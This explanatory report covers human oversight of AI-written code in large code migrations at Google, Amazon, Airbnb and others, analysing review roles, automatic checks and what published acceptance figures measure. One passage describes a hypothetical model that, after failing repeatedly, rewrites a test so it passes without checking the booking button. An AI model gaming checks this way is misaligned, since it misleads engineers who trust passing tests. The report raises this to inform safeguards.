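# Human oversight of AI-written code in large industrial code migrations

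## Code migrations and the path of an AI-written change into production

A code migration makes the same kind of change across a large body of existing code. Examples include replacing one library with another, moving to a newer version of a programming language, and widening the numbers that a system uses as customer identifiers. Large companies have run migrations for decades, at first by hand and later with programs that rewrite other programs. In recent years, some have used large language models, AI systems that take written instructions and return text or code, for part of the editing. Engineers still check much of the AI-written code before customers depend on it.

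Migrations often wait for years, because they compete with work that customers can see. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, describe a long tail of migrations at the financial-data company that are worth doing but never urgent enough to displace new features. The company's experts estimated that one of them, a change of build tool, would take about two person-days per repository by hand, or more than 13,000 person-days across some 6,700 candidate repositories. The essay *Migrations* describes migrations as accepting less contribution today in exchange for more capacity tomorrow, which makes them controversial to schedule.

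Ordering every team to do its own share of a migration does not solve the problem. Wright, in *Large-Scale Changes*, an account of Google's practice before language models, calls such an order an "unfunded mandate" because each team has to learn an unfamiliar change, while the benefit is spread thinly over the whole company. Meanwhile, engineers keep modeling new code on old code, so the old pattern spreads. Some systems are so old and obscure that nobody dares to touch them.

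Migrations are slow even when a company commits to them. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier manual migration of a single identifier at Google took around two years. At Spotify, an upgrade of the Java runtime, the software that runs its Java programs, once took eight months and about 2,000 semiautomated pull requests. Google engineers surveyed for *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (2023) named ten kinds of technical debt, meaning past shortcuts and outdated code that slow present work. Needed or unfinished migrations hindered them most often.

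### Basic terms

A company keeps its code in repositories, which record every version of every file. To change the code, an engineer proposes a set of edits called a pull request, or a changelist at Google. Colleagues read and comment on it, then approve or reject it. Merging a pull request means accepting it into the shared code.

Automatic checks run on the proposal without human judgement. The build turns source files into a program that a computer can run. It fails if, for instance, one file passes on a kind of value that another file cannot accept, so a successful build shows that the parts fit together. A unit test runs a small piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing the test shows that the code behaves correctly only in the cases it covers.

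A change normally needs approval from the owning team, the team responsible for that code, before it is merged. Merged code may not go live immediately. In a staged rollout, engineers first release it to a small share of servers or users, so that faults appear while they affect few people.

### From search to rollout

Google's replacement of Joda time, an old Java library for dates and times, illustrates the usual sequence. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's code still used the library in thousands of places.

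The work starts with a search for files that use the old time types, done by a program built on Kythe, Google's index of which pieces of code refer to which others. The migration driver, the engineer or central team that runs the migration, then decides how far to go. In this case the drivers began with directories whose reviewers had time to spare. Some edits would have altered an interface, the agreed form in which one component passes data to another, and so required changes to code that nobody was ready to change. At those boundaries the edit inserts a function that converts between the old type and the new. A search can also leave some cases undecided. In Google's migration of 32-bit identifiers to 64-bit ones, fixed rules sorted most locations and developers decided the rest.

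Next the driver writes the instructions. The prompt for the time library reads much like guidance for a human engineer. It lists direct replacements for most types and includes a warning that `Interval`, a span with a definite start and end, has no exact counterpart and needs care. The instructions apply to every file, so an omission can lead to the same mistake in hundreds of places.

The model receives the files and returns a list of differences, with no human decisions in between. Files that depend on each other go into a single request where possible, because the model keeps no record between requests of whether neighbouring files have already moved to the new types.

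The change then goes through automatic checks. Ziftci and colleagues ran the checks that needed the least computation first. Their system checked that the model had finished its answer, that it had changed more than the spacing, and that the file still parsed. It then used the model to judge whether the change was necessary before running the build and the tests. A file that failed went to a developer for manual work. The toolkit that Nikolov and colleagues describe can instead send the error message back to the model for a repair. People make the decisions behind this step earlier, when the driver chooses the checks and when the owning team writes its tests or fails to write them.

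The driver then reads the remaining edits, corrects the model's mistakes and decides whether the change is ready to send for review. Google's system for large-scale changes splits the change by code ownership and sends each piece to a reviewer from the owning team, who can approve it, request changes or reject it.

At Google, an author can set a change to merge into the shared code automatically once the review is complete and the tests pass, so the real decision is made at approval. Rollout can still require human attention. Of the 39 identifiers that Ziftci and colleagues followed, two affected so many teams that the owners had to manage a slow release without help from the automated system.

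### Rules and models

Before language models, programs produced the edits by following rules. A rule can be as simple as a pair of examples. Wasserman's *Scalable, Example-Based Refactorings with Refaster* presents a Google tool that takes Java code in its old and new forms and applies the same substitution elsewhere. *Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR* (Wright, Jasper and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that transforms C++ code by combining a compiler framework, which analyses the code's structure, with a system that spreads the job over many machines. Wright reports that such tools, together with the review system around them, let Google create, test, review and submit thousands of changes a day.

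A rule always gives the same output for the same input. A faulty rule therefore causes the same error wherever it applies, and correcting the rule repairs every file. Google's engineers came to trust rule-based edits more than some of their own tests, so much that the submission system ignored any test that had recently been failing at random. Most of the changes were also meant to preserve the software's behaviour, which made that trust easier to justify.

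Rule-based migration fails on irregular code. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) explains that rules work well on uniform changes with few edge cases but run into limits when an interface changes together with all its uses and tests. Google's upgrade of old tests from the JUnit3 library to JUnit4 was relatively simple for a person, but the engineers judged it infeasible with rules alone because there were so many exceptions. At Spotify, a script that updates Java dependencies grew to more than 20,000 lines as engineers added corner cases, even though the core task is straightforward (*1,500+ PRs Later*, 2025).

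A language model can handle much of this variety from a short instruction in English. Ziftci and colleagues show an edit in which the model changed an identifier in a test to a larger number and also changed the same number inside a database query, where it appeared only as text. But the model sometimes reformatted lines for no reason, added pointless comments or made irrelevant changes, and the same request could produce different edits on different runs. A reviewer who has checked ten files edited by a sound rule can reasonably trust the eleventh if it has the same form. The reviewer has less reason to trust the eleventh file when a model made the edits, because an error can appear in any file, including an easy one.

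Google and Bloomberg therefore give the model only part of the job and leave most of the searching and checking to conventional programs. Bloomberg's engineers tried using a model to sort packages into types but dropped it, partly because it could assign the same package to different types on different runs. As models improved, Corchero and colleagues let them do more of the writing but never moved a validation rule into the model, reasoning that one missed error could harm hundreds of repositories.

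### The driver and the owner

The two people who read an AI-written change before it merges know different things. The migration driver wrote the instructions, has seen the same edit in many files and has learned which mistakes the model tends to make. Wright observes that errors in a migration usually fall into a small set of categories, so a central team can keep a playbook for them. But a driver usually lacks knowledge of the particular code being changed, such as why a test expects an odd value, which other system reads the output, or how much harm a fault there would do.

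The owning team's reviewer knows the code being changed but may never have used the new library. The reviewer also sees only part of the migration, and so cannot easily tell whether an error is isolated or repeated throughout the batch. In the study by Ziftci and colleagues, three developers produced changes that went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams.

A second reviewer adds less protection than one might expect. Code owners at Google often gave centrally produced changes only a cursory look, which Wright attributes to too much trust in the engineers behind them. Google responded by sending changes to local owners only where their knowledge of the context was needed. The rest went to a single "global approver", who could approve changes anywhere in the repository. This person used pattern-matching tools to approve edits that looked as expected and read only the exceptions. That method depends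 on edits being similar to one another. A model's edits vary even when they are correct, so the method would probably work poorly for them. In the AI-assisted migrations of identifiers and JUnit tests, Google sent the changes to the owners.

Code owners also have limited time to review changes. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that in 2013 Google began to weigh each proposed large-scale change against the reviewer time it would take, and that the number of such changes then fell. Language models have made the problem worse by making edits easier to produce. During the JUnit upgrade, Nikolov and colleagues limited how many changes they generated each week because the engineers could not review them any faster.

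### One repository or thousands

Who must approve a migration depends partly on how a company stores its code. Google keeps the vast majority of its code in one repository, which held about two billion lines in January 2015. Every directory has owners who control what enters it, but most developers can read the code and propose edits anywhere. A shared index and test system cover the whole repository, and one person can hold approval rights over all of it.

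Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, publishes rules of this kind. Its *Chrome Large Scale Changes* lets an engineer with temporary global rights approve every piece of a migration on the owners' behalf, while a colleague spot-checks the set. Where that seems inappropriate, the pieces go to the owners of each directory.

Google has a single repository, but Wright reports that it long ago gave up making sweeping edits in one change, because somebody is always working on some of the files and a failure is hard to trace in a change of 10,000 files. Corchero and colleagues contrast their own position with Google's, where they say a single change can update all the affected code at once, but this is possible only for changes of moderate size. The advantage of a single repository lies more in common tools and the option of central approval.

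Bloomberg and Spotify spread their code over thousands of repositories. A migration there needs a separate pull request for each repository, which may have its own owners, tests and release schedule. Spotify found that owners could take weeks or months to merge most of a large batch. With separate repositories, a change normally needs the owner's consent, though a company can alter that by policy. Under Spotify's Fleet Management programme, the author of a change can set it to merge without human review once it passes the tests, unless the owning team has opted out.

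### Model generations

Most published figures on AI-written migrations come from models of 2024 to early 2026. Ziftci and colleagues used one fixed version of Google's Gemini model throughout a twelve-month study. Some files were too long for it, a limit that later versions eased. Corchero and colleagues, who counted the outcomes of their pull requests on 30 June 2026, call their findings "time-bound". Their success rates reflect Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as of April 2026, and they expect those rates to shift as models improve. Stronger models were in use by December 2026 and may do better than these figures show.

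## Edit records at Google: how much AI-written code was kept

Google's review system saves successive versions of a proposed change, so researchers can compare what a model wrote with what engineers merged. Ziftci and colleagues made that comparison for 39 migrations, each of which widened one kind of identifier from 32 to 64 bits. Three developers ran the migrations over twelve months and submitted 595 code changes. Two of them submitted 541 of those changes (290 and 251). The 306 reviewers worked in 37 offices across 12 time zones. If each change had one reviewer, the average reviewer reviewed about two changes.

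### An edit that compiles and is wrong

A 32-bit whole number cannot go above 2,147,483,647, so a system that uses such numbers to identify its records eventually runs out of them. Ziftci and colleagues explain the fix with an invented online toy shop, where each toy has a number called `toy_id`. The migration starts by changing the declared type of `toy_id` from a 32-bit to a 64-bit number.

Some of the shop's code then stops compiling. One line copies the identifier into a 32-bit variable, which the Java compiler rejects because a 64-bit number might not fit. Nobody can overlook this error because the build fails until somebody fixes it.

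Another line is more dangerous. The shop uses the first bit of the identifier to mark toys made after 2024. To read that bit, the program shifts the 32-bit identifier right by 31 places, which moves the first bit to the last position. A 64-bit identifier has to be shifted by 63 places. But the shift function already accepts 64-bit numbers, so the line still compiles with the old value of 31. A text search for the identifier finds the line but doesn't show that the 31 has to change.

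Tests can also miss the error. Both shifts give the same answer for any identifier that fits in 32 bits, so a test that keeps its old, small numbers passes either way. The migration prompt included an instruction to replace test identifiers with values above ten billion, which don't fit in 32 bits, but even these can miss the error. In the example as printed, the program checks only whether the shifted number equals 1. Ten billion and one becomes 4 after a shift of 31 places and 0 after a shift of 63, so the check fails both times. An identifier of three billion would expose the error, because it gives 1 with the wrong shift and 0 with the right one. A reviewer who knows what the first bit means could spot the problem even if no test used such a value.

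The system also had to find such lines, so it looked up every piece of code that referred to the identifier, then the code that referred to that code, and so on for up to five steps. Searching further made the list long and added little relevant code. Because the search could miss distant uses, Ziftci and colleagues relied on the owning teams' tests, and in some cases on a slow rollout, to reveal them.

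### The six automatic checks

The model received each file whole, with comments on the lines that probably needed work, and could edit any other line too. Because its answers varied, the system made three attempts at each file and picked at random among the successful ones. The edited file had to pass six checks in this order:

1. The model returned a complete answer. This check fails if the file is too long, the server is down or the system has used up its computing quota.
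2. The model changed more than spaces and line breaks.
3. The file still follows the grammar of its programming language, and its structure differs from that of the original.
4. The model, shown the file before and after the edit, agrees that the change was necessary.
5. The change does not break the build.
6. The regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works, all pass.

The first three checks and the build remove broken or empty edits. Only the necessity check and the tests help indicate whether an edit does the right thing, and neither is very strong evidence. The necessity check depends on a model's judgement. Nikolov and Taneja found that Google's model was right 91% of the time on a related task, deciding beforehand whether a Java file needed an edit. Tests cover only some cases. In the toy shop, a file that kept the shift of 31 could pass all six checks, and the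 migration driver and the owning team would then have to catch it.

### Counting the edits

Ziftci and colleagues measured work by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If the model began a change, they counted the distance from the original file to the model's version as the model's work, and the distance from that version to the one developers finally submitted as human work. If people wrote the whole change, they counted the full distance as human work.

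| Who made the change | Changes | Share of all 595 | Share of the 443 begun by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 214 | 36% | 48% |
| Model first, then people | 229 | 38% | 52% |
| People alone | 152 | 26% | not applicable |

The paper's summary reports that the model generated 74% of the changes, which is the total of the first two rows. But people edited more than half of those before merging them. Changes accepted without edits made up 36% of all submitted changes and 48% (214 of 443) of those the model began.

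The 229 edited changes are the study's best evidence that human checking made a difference, because the model's files had already passed all six checks. However, the counts do not separate corrections of real faults from tidying, or show whether the migration driver or the owning team noticed the problem.

The model did better by characters, making 64,996 of the 93,574 character edits, or 69%. But edit distance doesn't measure how much an edit matters. Changing the shift from 31 to 63 counts as two edits, while changing a test identifier from 1 to 10,000,000,001 counts as eleven, including the L that Java requires at the end. A model could therefore score very well by filling in long test values while leaving the short, difficult edits to people.

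The measure also counts reverted work twice. If the model adds ten characters and a developer deletes them, each gets credit for ten edits, although the merged file is unchanged. So the 69% is the model's share of the edits, and the share of its work that survived could be higher or lower. The published totals set a minimum of 56%, because even if every human edit had undone one of the model's, 36,418 of the model's 64,996 edits would remain. The real share was probably well above that, since many of the human edits were in changes that the model did not edit.

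Human effort is harder to measure from these records. If a developer tries three corrections and keeps the last, only the last counts. A developer can also study a change for an hour and approve it unedited, which adds nothing to the human total. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance may not capture the mental effort involved.

Counting whole changes has the opposite bias, because correcting a single character moves a change from "untouched" to "edited". The changes averaged between three and four files. If mistakes occurred independently in each file, an untouched rate of 48% for changes of that size would mean that around 80% of the files needed no correction. Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how strongly the result depends on whether changes or files are counted.

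These figures cover only changes that developers eventually submitted. The 595 do not include proposals that an owner refused or a driver abandoned, so nobody can calculate a merge rate from the figures.

### Where people stepped in

After the migrations, Ziftci and colleagues interviewed the three developers about the manual work, some of which came from the model's weaknesses. Besides the pointless reformatting and comments, and the files that were too long, the model handled some programming languages worse than others. It did well in Java, C++ and Python but had seen too little Dart, a language used mainly for apps, during training. Three identifiers that appeared heavily in Dart code had lower AI-authored shares.

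Other manual work came from test suites that were already failing for reasons unrelated to the migration. The system could not distinguish these failures from ones caused by the model, so it held back good edits along with bad ones. Before the migration could continue, the developers had to ask the owners to repair their tests.

Google tests that compare a program's output with a saved copy, called a golden, caused a similar problem. When a migration changes the output on purpose, somebody has to run a special tool to update the golden. The automated system could not run those tools, so the tests failed and a developer took over. A better model alone would not have solved either problem, because the first required a colleague to repair a test and the second required a system that could run more tools.

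The developers described causes for the manual changes other than irrelevant output from the model, so Ziftci and colleagues cannot be right when they at one point attribute all the changes to it. The developers also made some edits by hand early on, while they were still learning the system. They practiced on small identifiers first, which partly explains why some of the smallest migrations had low AI-authored shares. There is no breakdown of the manual changes by cause.

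The two largest of the 39 migrations were also the two that needed a slow, manually managed release. Together they accounted for about half of all the edited characters and touched roughly 800 files, while the smallest migration changed 23 characters in a single file. The model wrote 72% of the edits in the largest migration, but the owners still had to manage its release manually.

### JUnit, Joda time and experiment flags

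Nikolov and colleagues describe four migrations that used language models, including the identifier work. In that migration, AI wrote 80% of the modifications, but people had to revert at least something in most cases. This is consistent with Ziftci and colleagues' count, in which people edited 229 of the 443 changes that the model began. According to heise's *Google Ads rebuilds itself with AI*, a German news report on the paper, the model's usual mistake was to change too much. Such mistakes are relatively easy to correct if a reviewer notices them, because the reviewer only has to remove text, but someone still has to read every edited line to find them.

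Upgrading old tests from JUnit3 to JUnit4 produced the highest published acceptance rate. Engineers changed 5,359 files in three months, and about 87% of the AI-written code went into the repository unchanged.

Checking edits to tests is different from checking edits to other code, however, because the edited file is itself a check. JUnit3 recognises a test by its name, while JUnit4 normally recognises it by the `@Test` marker above it. If an edit leaves out the marker on one test, the file can still compile and its other tests can still pass, but the unmarked test no longer runs. A reviewer would have to notice that it was missing from the results. The 87% therefore shows how much code people left unchanged, not how much was correct.

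Because the team capped the number of changes per week, the three months do not show how fast the model could work, either. Output averaged about 400 files a week over the period. A faster model would have left that average almost unchanged, but adding reviewers or making changes quicker to read could have raised it.

The other two migrations involved different kinds of judgement. In the Joda time migration, `Interval` had no counterpart in the new library, so replacing it sometimes meant changing a program's logic. A developer must then decide how to represent the span of time and check every function that receives it. Nikolov and colleagues reported difficulty completing the migration, which was still under way when they wrote their paper.

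The last migration removed old experiment flags, which are switches in the code that turn a trial feature on for some users. When the trial ends, the switch and the losing version of the feature are useless but stay in the code until somebody deletes them. A reviewer mainly needs to know whether the trial has ended and which version won, and the code may not show this. Edit distance would also be a poor measure here, since one correct decision can delete hundreds of lines.

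### Why 69%, 80% and 87% can all be true

The three best-known percentages from these projects and two less familiar ones all measure different things, so they are not competing estimates of how good the model was.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what total | Migration and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | Character edits by the model | All character edits, by model or people | 39 identifiers (Ziftci and colleagues) |
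| 80% | Modifications by the model | All modifications in merged changes | Identifiers (Nikolov and Taneja) |
| 87% | AI-written code merged unchanged | All AI-written code | JUnit (Nikolov and colleagues) |
| Over 75% | AI-written character changes that were merged | All AI-written character changes | Average over several migrations (Nikolov and Taneja) |
| 48% | Changes merged with no human edit | Changes begun by the model | 39 identifiers (Ziftci and colleagues) |

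These measures can give very different results for the same work. In a hypothetical example, a model adds 100 characters to a file, and a developer deletes 13 of them and types 22 new ones elsewhere. The developer has kept 87% of the model's text. The merged file has 109 new characters, of which the model wrote 87, or 80%. By edit distance, the model made 100 of the 135 edits, or 74%. The unedited acceptance rate for whole changes is zero, because the developer edited the only change.

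The 69% and the 80% are the most comparable figures, since both describe authorship in identifier migrations. Nikolov and Taneja published the 80% in July 2024 without defining a "modification", and they may have covered a different set of identifiers, so the lower figure does not show that the model got worse. The 87% is comparable to the "over 75%" because both describe how much of the model's output was kept. That comparison suggests that the JUnit tests were easier for the model than the average migration.

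In everyday coding at Google, the measured share of AI-written code depends heavily on whether pasted text is counted. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, examined code completion, which suggests the next words or lines while a developer types. Over four weeks in March 2025, accepted suggestions made up 28.7% of new characters if the total included pasted text, and 70.6% if it did not. Out of every 100 new characters, developers accepted about 29 from the model, typed 12 and pasted 59.

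The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the company-wide share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025. Google says that its developers review this code, but the 75% figure measures only how much code the AI produced, not whether developers rewrote a third of it or approved it unread.

Nikolov and Taneja reported that AI wrote 80% of the modifications in the merged changes and people wrote the remaining 20%. Some press accounts misreported this figure, including heise, which wrote that human reviewers passed 80% of the model's changes as correct. This implies that reviewers found fault with one AI edit in five, but the 80% figure doesn't measure error rates.

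### Did the migrations take half the time?

Nikolov and Taneja also reported that AI had cut the total time spent on the identifier migration by an estimated 50%, according to the engineers who did the work. Ziftci and colleagues give the same estimate for their 39 migrations, again based on the judgment of the three developers. They acknowledge that nobody timed the work, that there was no comparison group working without the model, and that the developers may have been generous because their feedback had helped shape the system.

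Ziftci and colleagues support the estimate by noting that it is roughly in line with the model's share of the changes (74%) and of the character edits (69%). This is weak support, because editing is only one part of a migration. Having the model do 69% of the editing, with nothing else changed, would halve the total time only if editing had previously taken up 72% of it (0.50 divided by 0.69) and checking the model's work took no time, and neither is likely.

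A large saving is still plausible, because the system did more than write code. Developers praised its search, which was more accurate than their earlier text searches, and its automatic test runs, which they didn't have to start or wait for. Nikolov and Taneja say that one engineer could now generate all the necessary changes, which greatly reduced the need to coordinate with others. Much of this help came from conventional programs and central organisation. Ziftci and colleagues say that their study cannot separate the contributions of each part, so it would be wrong to credit the whole 50% to the language model.

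Retellings have made the estimate sound firmer than it is. DX's *How Google is accelerating code migrations with AI*, a newsletter from a company that sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, notes that this type of migration had taken two years by hand and says that Google "cut that time in half". The two years were the calendar time for a single identifier, whereas the developers estimated the work they had put into 39. Halving the work may not shorten the calendar time if the owners insist on a slow rollout.

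Google's accounts of these migrations give 50% as an estimate of time saved. None of them supports another version of the figure, in which engineers spent half their time validating the AI's output, and none gives the share of the remaining time that went into checking. Nikolov and Taneja come closest, saying that engineers still needed time to analyse the files and review the changes. Heise reports that the gain in coding alone was above 50% and that extra testing effort offset part of it, but does not say how much.

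Google has records that could give a better answer. For a separate tool, which makes small edits on request, Tabachnyk and colleagues used activity logs to compare about 36,000 developers who adopted it during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes a month than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%). The effect was largest in the first two months, perhaps because the tool was new. Active coding time per change, adjusted for size, showed no statistically significant difference. These results concern a different tool, so they cannot confirm or refute the 50% figure. But they show that Google can measure the active time behind a change, and similar logs from the migrations would be better evidence than the developers' recollections.

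A full account would also include the reviewers' time. The three developers knew roughly how much of their own time they had saved, but they could hardly know how long 306 colleagues had spent reading the results. Owners have to review manual migrations too, so the relevant figure is any extra time that AI-written code takes to read. Neither the identifier study nor the JUnit figures include it.

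Later evidence from ordinary software development suggests that checking AI-written code can take considerable work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, likewise reports that reviewing and integrating code replaced writing it as her team's bottleneck. In *Balancing AI tensions*, DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, calls the extra work a "verification tax" because developers often use the time they saved writing code to check what the AI wrote.

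None of these three sources covers migrations separately, and repetition may make migrations easier to review. At Bloomberg, though, Corchero and colleagues found that when pull requests became easier to produce, the teams that owned the code still had to review, test and deploy them. Google has since used AI for larger conversions, including one between machine-learning frameworks that Google Cloud expected to take hundreds of engineer-years by hand. At that scale, a few extra minutes of review per file would take up a lot of engineers' time.

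## Acceptance figures published by Amazon and Airbnb

Amazon and Airbnb have published less detail about their AI-assisted migrations than Google has. Outsiders cannot compare what the AI wrote with what engineers merged, as Ziftci and colleagues did at Google, and have to rely on totals the companies chose to release. Amazon's best-known figure is that its developers shipped 79% of a tool's proposed changes without editing them. Airbnb reported that its system converted 97% of about 3,500 test files automatically.

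### What Amazon counted

In August 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described how the company's developers had used Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that Amazon also sells, to move its own applications from older versions of Java to Java 17. In under six months, Amazon had upgraded more than half of the Java systems it had in live use. Jassy estimated the saving at 4,500 developer-years and added that developers "shipped 79% of the auto-generated code reviews without any additional changes". The software developer Simon Willison republished the main passage of Jassy's account.

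A code review here is a whole proposed change, much like a pull request. A single correction excludes the whole review from the 79%, so the share of lines that developers kept was probably higher. The Decoder's *Amazon's AI assistant saves 4,500 years of development time* wrongly describes the figure as a share of AI-generated code. Because the 79% counts whole reviews, the nearest Google figure is the 48% from the identifier study, not the 87% from the JUnit upgrade. The remaining 21% of Amazon's reviews could include reviews that developers edited, rejected or abandoned.

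A language model did not write all of the accepted code. AWS, the Amazon cloud division that sells the tool, describes the process in *Dissecting the Performance Gains in Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation*. The tool first builds and tests the application in its old version of Java. Conventional rule-based programs then make the standard changes, and the tool builds and tests the result in Java 17. The model then repairs any remaining errors. An easy upgrade could therefore pass review with very little AI-written code.

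The rate also depends on the size of each review. In November 2024, AWS's *Amazon Q Java transformation launches Step-by-Step and Library Upgrades* announced that developers could receive an upgrade as several smaller changes and test them one at a time. An upgrade with a single mistake would have an unedited acceptance rate of zero if it were reviewed as a whole, but 75% if the same code were split into four reviews.

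Jassy did not report how many upgrades failed before anyone reviewed them, how long the reviewers spent, or what broke later. Amazon's researchers have used interviews to study how developers decide whether to accept such changes.

### How selection raises an acceptance rate

According to AWS's *Accelerate application upgrades with Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation*, a central team at Amazon helped choose which applications the tool would upgrade by analysing how likely it was to succeed on them. The team then grouped the selected applications into waves, assigned each upgrade to the team that owned the application and set a deadline. It also estimated how much engineering work would remain after the tool had run, so some unedited code reviews may have covered only part of an upgrade that people finished by hand.

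The tool supported the 30 most common Java libraries and performed worse on rarer or internal ones, so applications built from common libraries were more likely to be good candidates and less likely to need corrections.

Some of Amazon's customers prepared even more carefully. One financial-services firm spent about three weeks preparing for a two-day workshop in which 20 developers upgraded 20 applications. Many of the firm's applications relied on shared internal libraries, which the tool was not guaranteed to upgrade. The firm upgraded many of these libraries beforehand, partly by hand. AWS advises customers to begin with the components that other applications use most, but it does not report whether Amazon upgraded shared libraries first in its own campaign.

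One AWS test gives indirect evidence of how often the tool failed. AWS ran an improved version on 62 large open-source applications and reported an 85% higher success rate than with the previous version. It did not publish either rate, but even if the new version succeeded on all 62, the old one succeeded on only about 33, so it failed on nearly half of them or more. Amazon's own applications may have been easier, especially those selected for its campaign, and the campaign may have used a different version of the tool. Still, failures before review could have been common.

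A hypothetical company has 1,000 applications to upgrade. Its central team rules out 200 as unsuitable and runs the tool on the other 800. The tool produces a working version of 400, and each becomes one code review. Developers ship 316 of the 400 without edits.

| Total used | Applications | Share shipped unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for review | 400 | 79% |
| Attempted with the tool | 800 | 40% |
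| Needing an upgrade | 1,000 | 32% |

The company could truthfully announce any of the three percentages. If it had sent reviewers all 800 results, including those that didn't build, the tool's acceptance rate would have been about 40%. Stricter automatic checks can therefore raise the published rate even if the tool writes no better code. They also save reviewers from reading broken changes, which is a good reason to use them regardless of their effect on the rate.

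Amazon also reported upgrading more than half of its production systems, which shows that the campaign reached far beyond a few easy cases. But this total does not separate upgrades the tool completed from those that needed substantial manual work.

### The 4,500 developer-years

According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*, Amazon calculated its time saving by counting the Java dependencies it had migrated (the libraries its applications rely on) and assuming that a developer would typically need a day or more to migrate each one by hand. AWS calls the result conservative, but a developer who has upgraded a library in one application can usually do it faster in the next.

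Doing 4,500 years of work in six months would have taken 9,000 developers working on nothing else. Amazon was unlikely to assign that many people to Java upgrades, so it would probably have postponed much of the "saved" work. The upgrades still had value, but Amazon did not gain 4,500 years of developers' time for other projects.

The financial-services firm reported a much smaller saving per application than Amazon did. It saved an average of 24 hours, or 42% of the manual upgrade time, which implies that an upgrade took about 57 hours by hand and 33 with the tool. Jassy said Amazon's upgrade time fell from 50 developer-days to a few hours. Amazon's applications may have been harder to upgrade by hand, or the two companies may have counted different tasks.

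The $260 million in the title of AWS's account is a separate estimate of the annual savings from servers that Amazon could remove because Java 17 runs faster. The savings would have been the same if people had done every upgrade by hand.

### Airbnb's 3,500 test files

Airbnb builds its web pages from components using the React library. Its older tests used Enzyme, which gives a test access to a component's internal workings. In 2020, the company began writing new tests with React Testing Library, which checks what appears on the page instead. The two approaches differ so much that engineers often have to rewrite a test completely to convert it. Airbnb could not delete the old tests, because that would have left large parts of its code unchecked.

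Covey-Brandt, in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, describes how the company converted them. Each file went through the same steps:

1. The model rewrote the file for React Testing Library.
2. Jest, the program that runs the tests, had to report that they passed.
3. Two further checks looked for breaches of the coding rules and for mismatched types of data.
4. The system marked the file as complete.

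If a check failed, the system sent the model the error messages and the latest version of the file, then tried again up to a set limit. Most files of low or medium complexity passed within ten attempts. Harder files needed more context, so Airbnb's engineers added the component's source code, neighbouring tests and good examples from the same project to the prompts. Some prompts used as many as 50 related files. Covey-Brandt found that choosing the right files mattered more than perfecting the wording of the instructions.

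The first full run converted 75% of the files in four hours and left nearly 900 unfinished. Engineers then looked for common failures, picked five to ten files with the same problem and adjusted the prompts or scripts until those files passed. They ran the new version on all the remaining files and repeated the process. After four days, 97% of the files had passed.

Just under 100 files remained, and the system had already tried to migrate many of them 50 to 100 times. Engineers finished them by hand in another week, starting from the model's failed versions.

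Unlike Amazon's 79%, Airbnb's percentages cover all the files the company set out to convert, including those that failed. But they measure how many files passed automatic checks and do not show how many a reviewer later edited. Airbnb also reached 97% after engineers had repeatedly adjusted the system to the files that were failing. In slides for a talk, *AI-Accelerated Migrations*, Covey-Brandt (2025) warned that the final script would be "overfitted for the toughest targets", meaning too closely adapted to them. A new set of files might have a much lower success rate on the first run.

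The slides also give a rare figure for review time. The migration took four developer-weeks, "+ 2 more for code review", so review was a third of the total. Doing the migration by hand was estimated to take a year and a half. If the two review weeks were also developer-weeks of 40 hours, reviewers spent an average of about 85 seconds on each of the 3,400 files in that count. A reviewer could notice something odd in that time, but could hardly compare every old test with its replacement.

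### When the migrated file is the test

Quick review is riskier when a migration changes tests. An existing test may catch a model's mistake in ordinary code, but a test that the model got wrong may still pass.

Suppose a booking page has a "Reserve" button that should stay disabled until the guest chooses dates. The old test checks that the button is disabled. The model's first version of the new test fails because it cannot find the button. After several attempts, the model replaces the check with one that only confirms the page has loaded. The test now passes, but it would also pass if guests could reserve a room without dates.

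Repeated attempts increase this danger, because the model can pass the check by converting the test properly or by making the test easier to pass. Covey-Brandt recommends keeping validation outside the AI's control. This prevents the model from marking its own work as finished, but Jest still runs whatever test the model wrote.

Airbnb tried to preserve each test's intent, the behaviour it was written to check, by giving the model the old test and the component's source code. It also tracked code coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Covey-Brandt reports that the company maintained both, but doesn't give before-and-after figures or explain how engineers assessed intent.

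Coverage would not reveal the mistake in the booking example. Loading the page runs the code that disables the button, so coverage could stay the same after the test stopped checking the button. A better safeguard is to break the button on purpose and run both versions of the test. The old test should fail, and if the new one passes, it has lost that check. Covey-Brandt does not describe any safeguard of this kind.

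### The same migration at Slack and Asana

Slack, which had more than 15,000 Enzyme tests to convert, published two very different success rates for one conversion tool. Its *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* describes the tool as a combination of conversion rules and Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model. Engineers compared the tool's output on nine files of varying difficulty with conversions by Slack's developers and judged 80% of the content correct. But in a larger trial on 338 files, 22% of the tests (about 500 of roughly 2,300) ran and passed.

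Both figures can be right, because a single faulty import can stop a whole file from running even if most of its content is correct. Slack describes the 22% as a saving in developer time, but this does not follow from the count, because developers still had to check the tests that passed, and even a faulty conversion may have saved them some typing.

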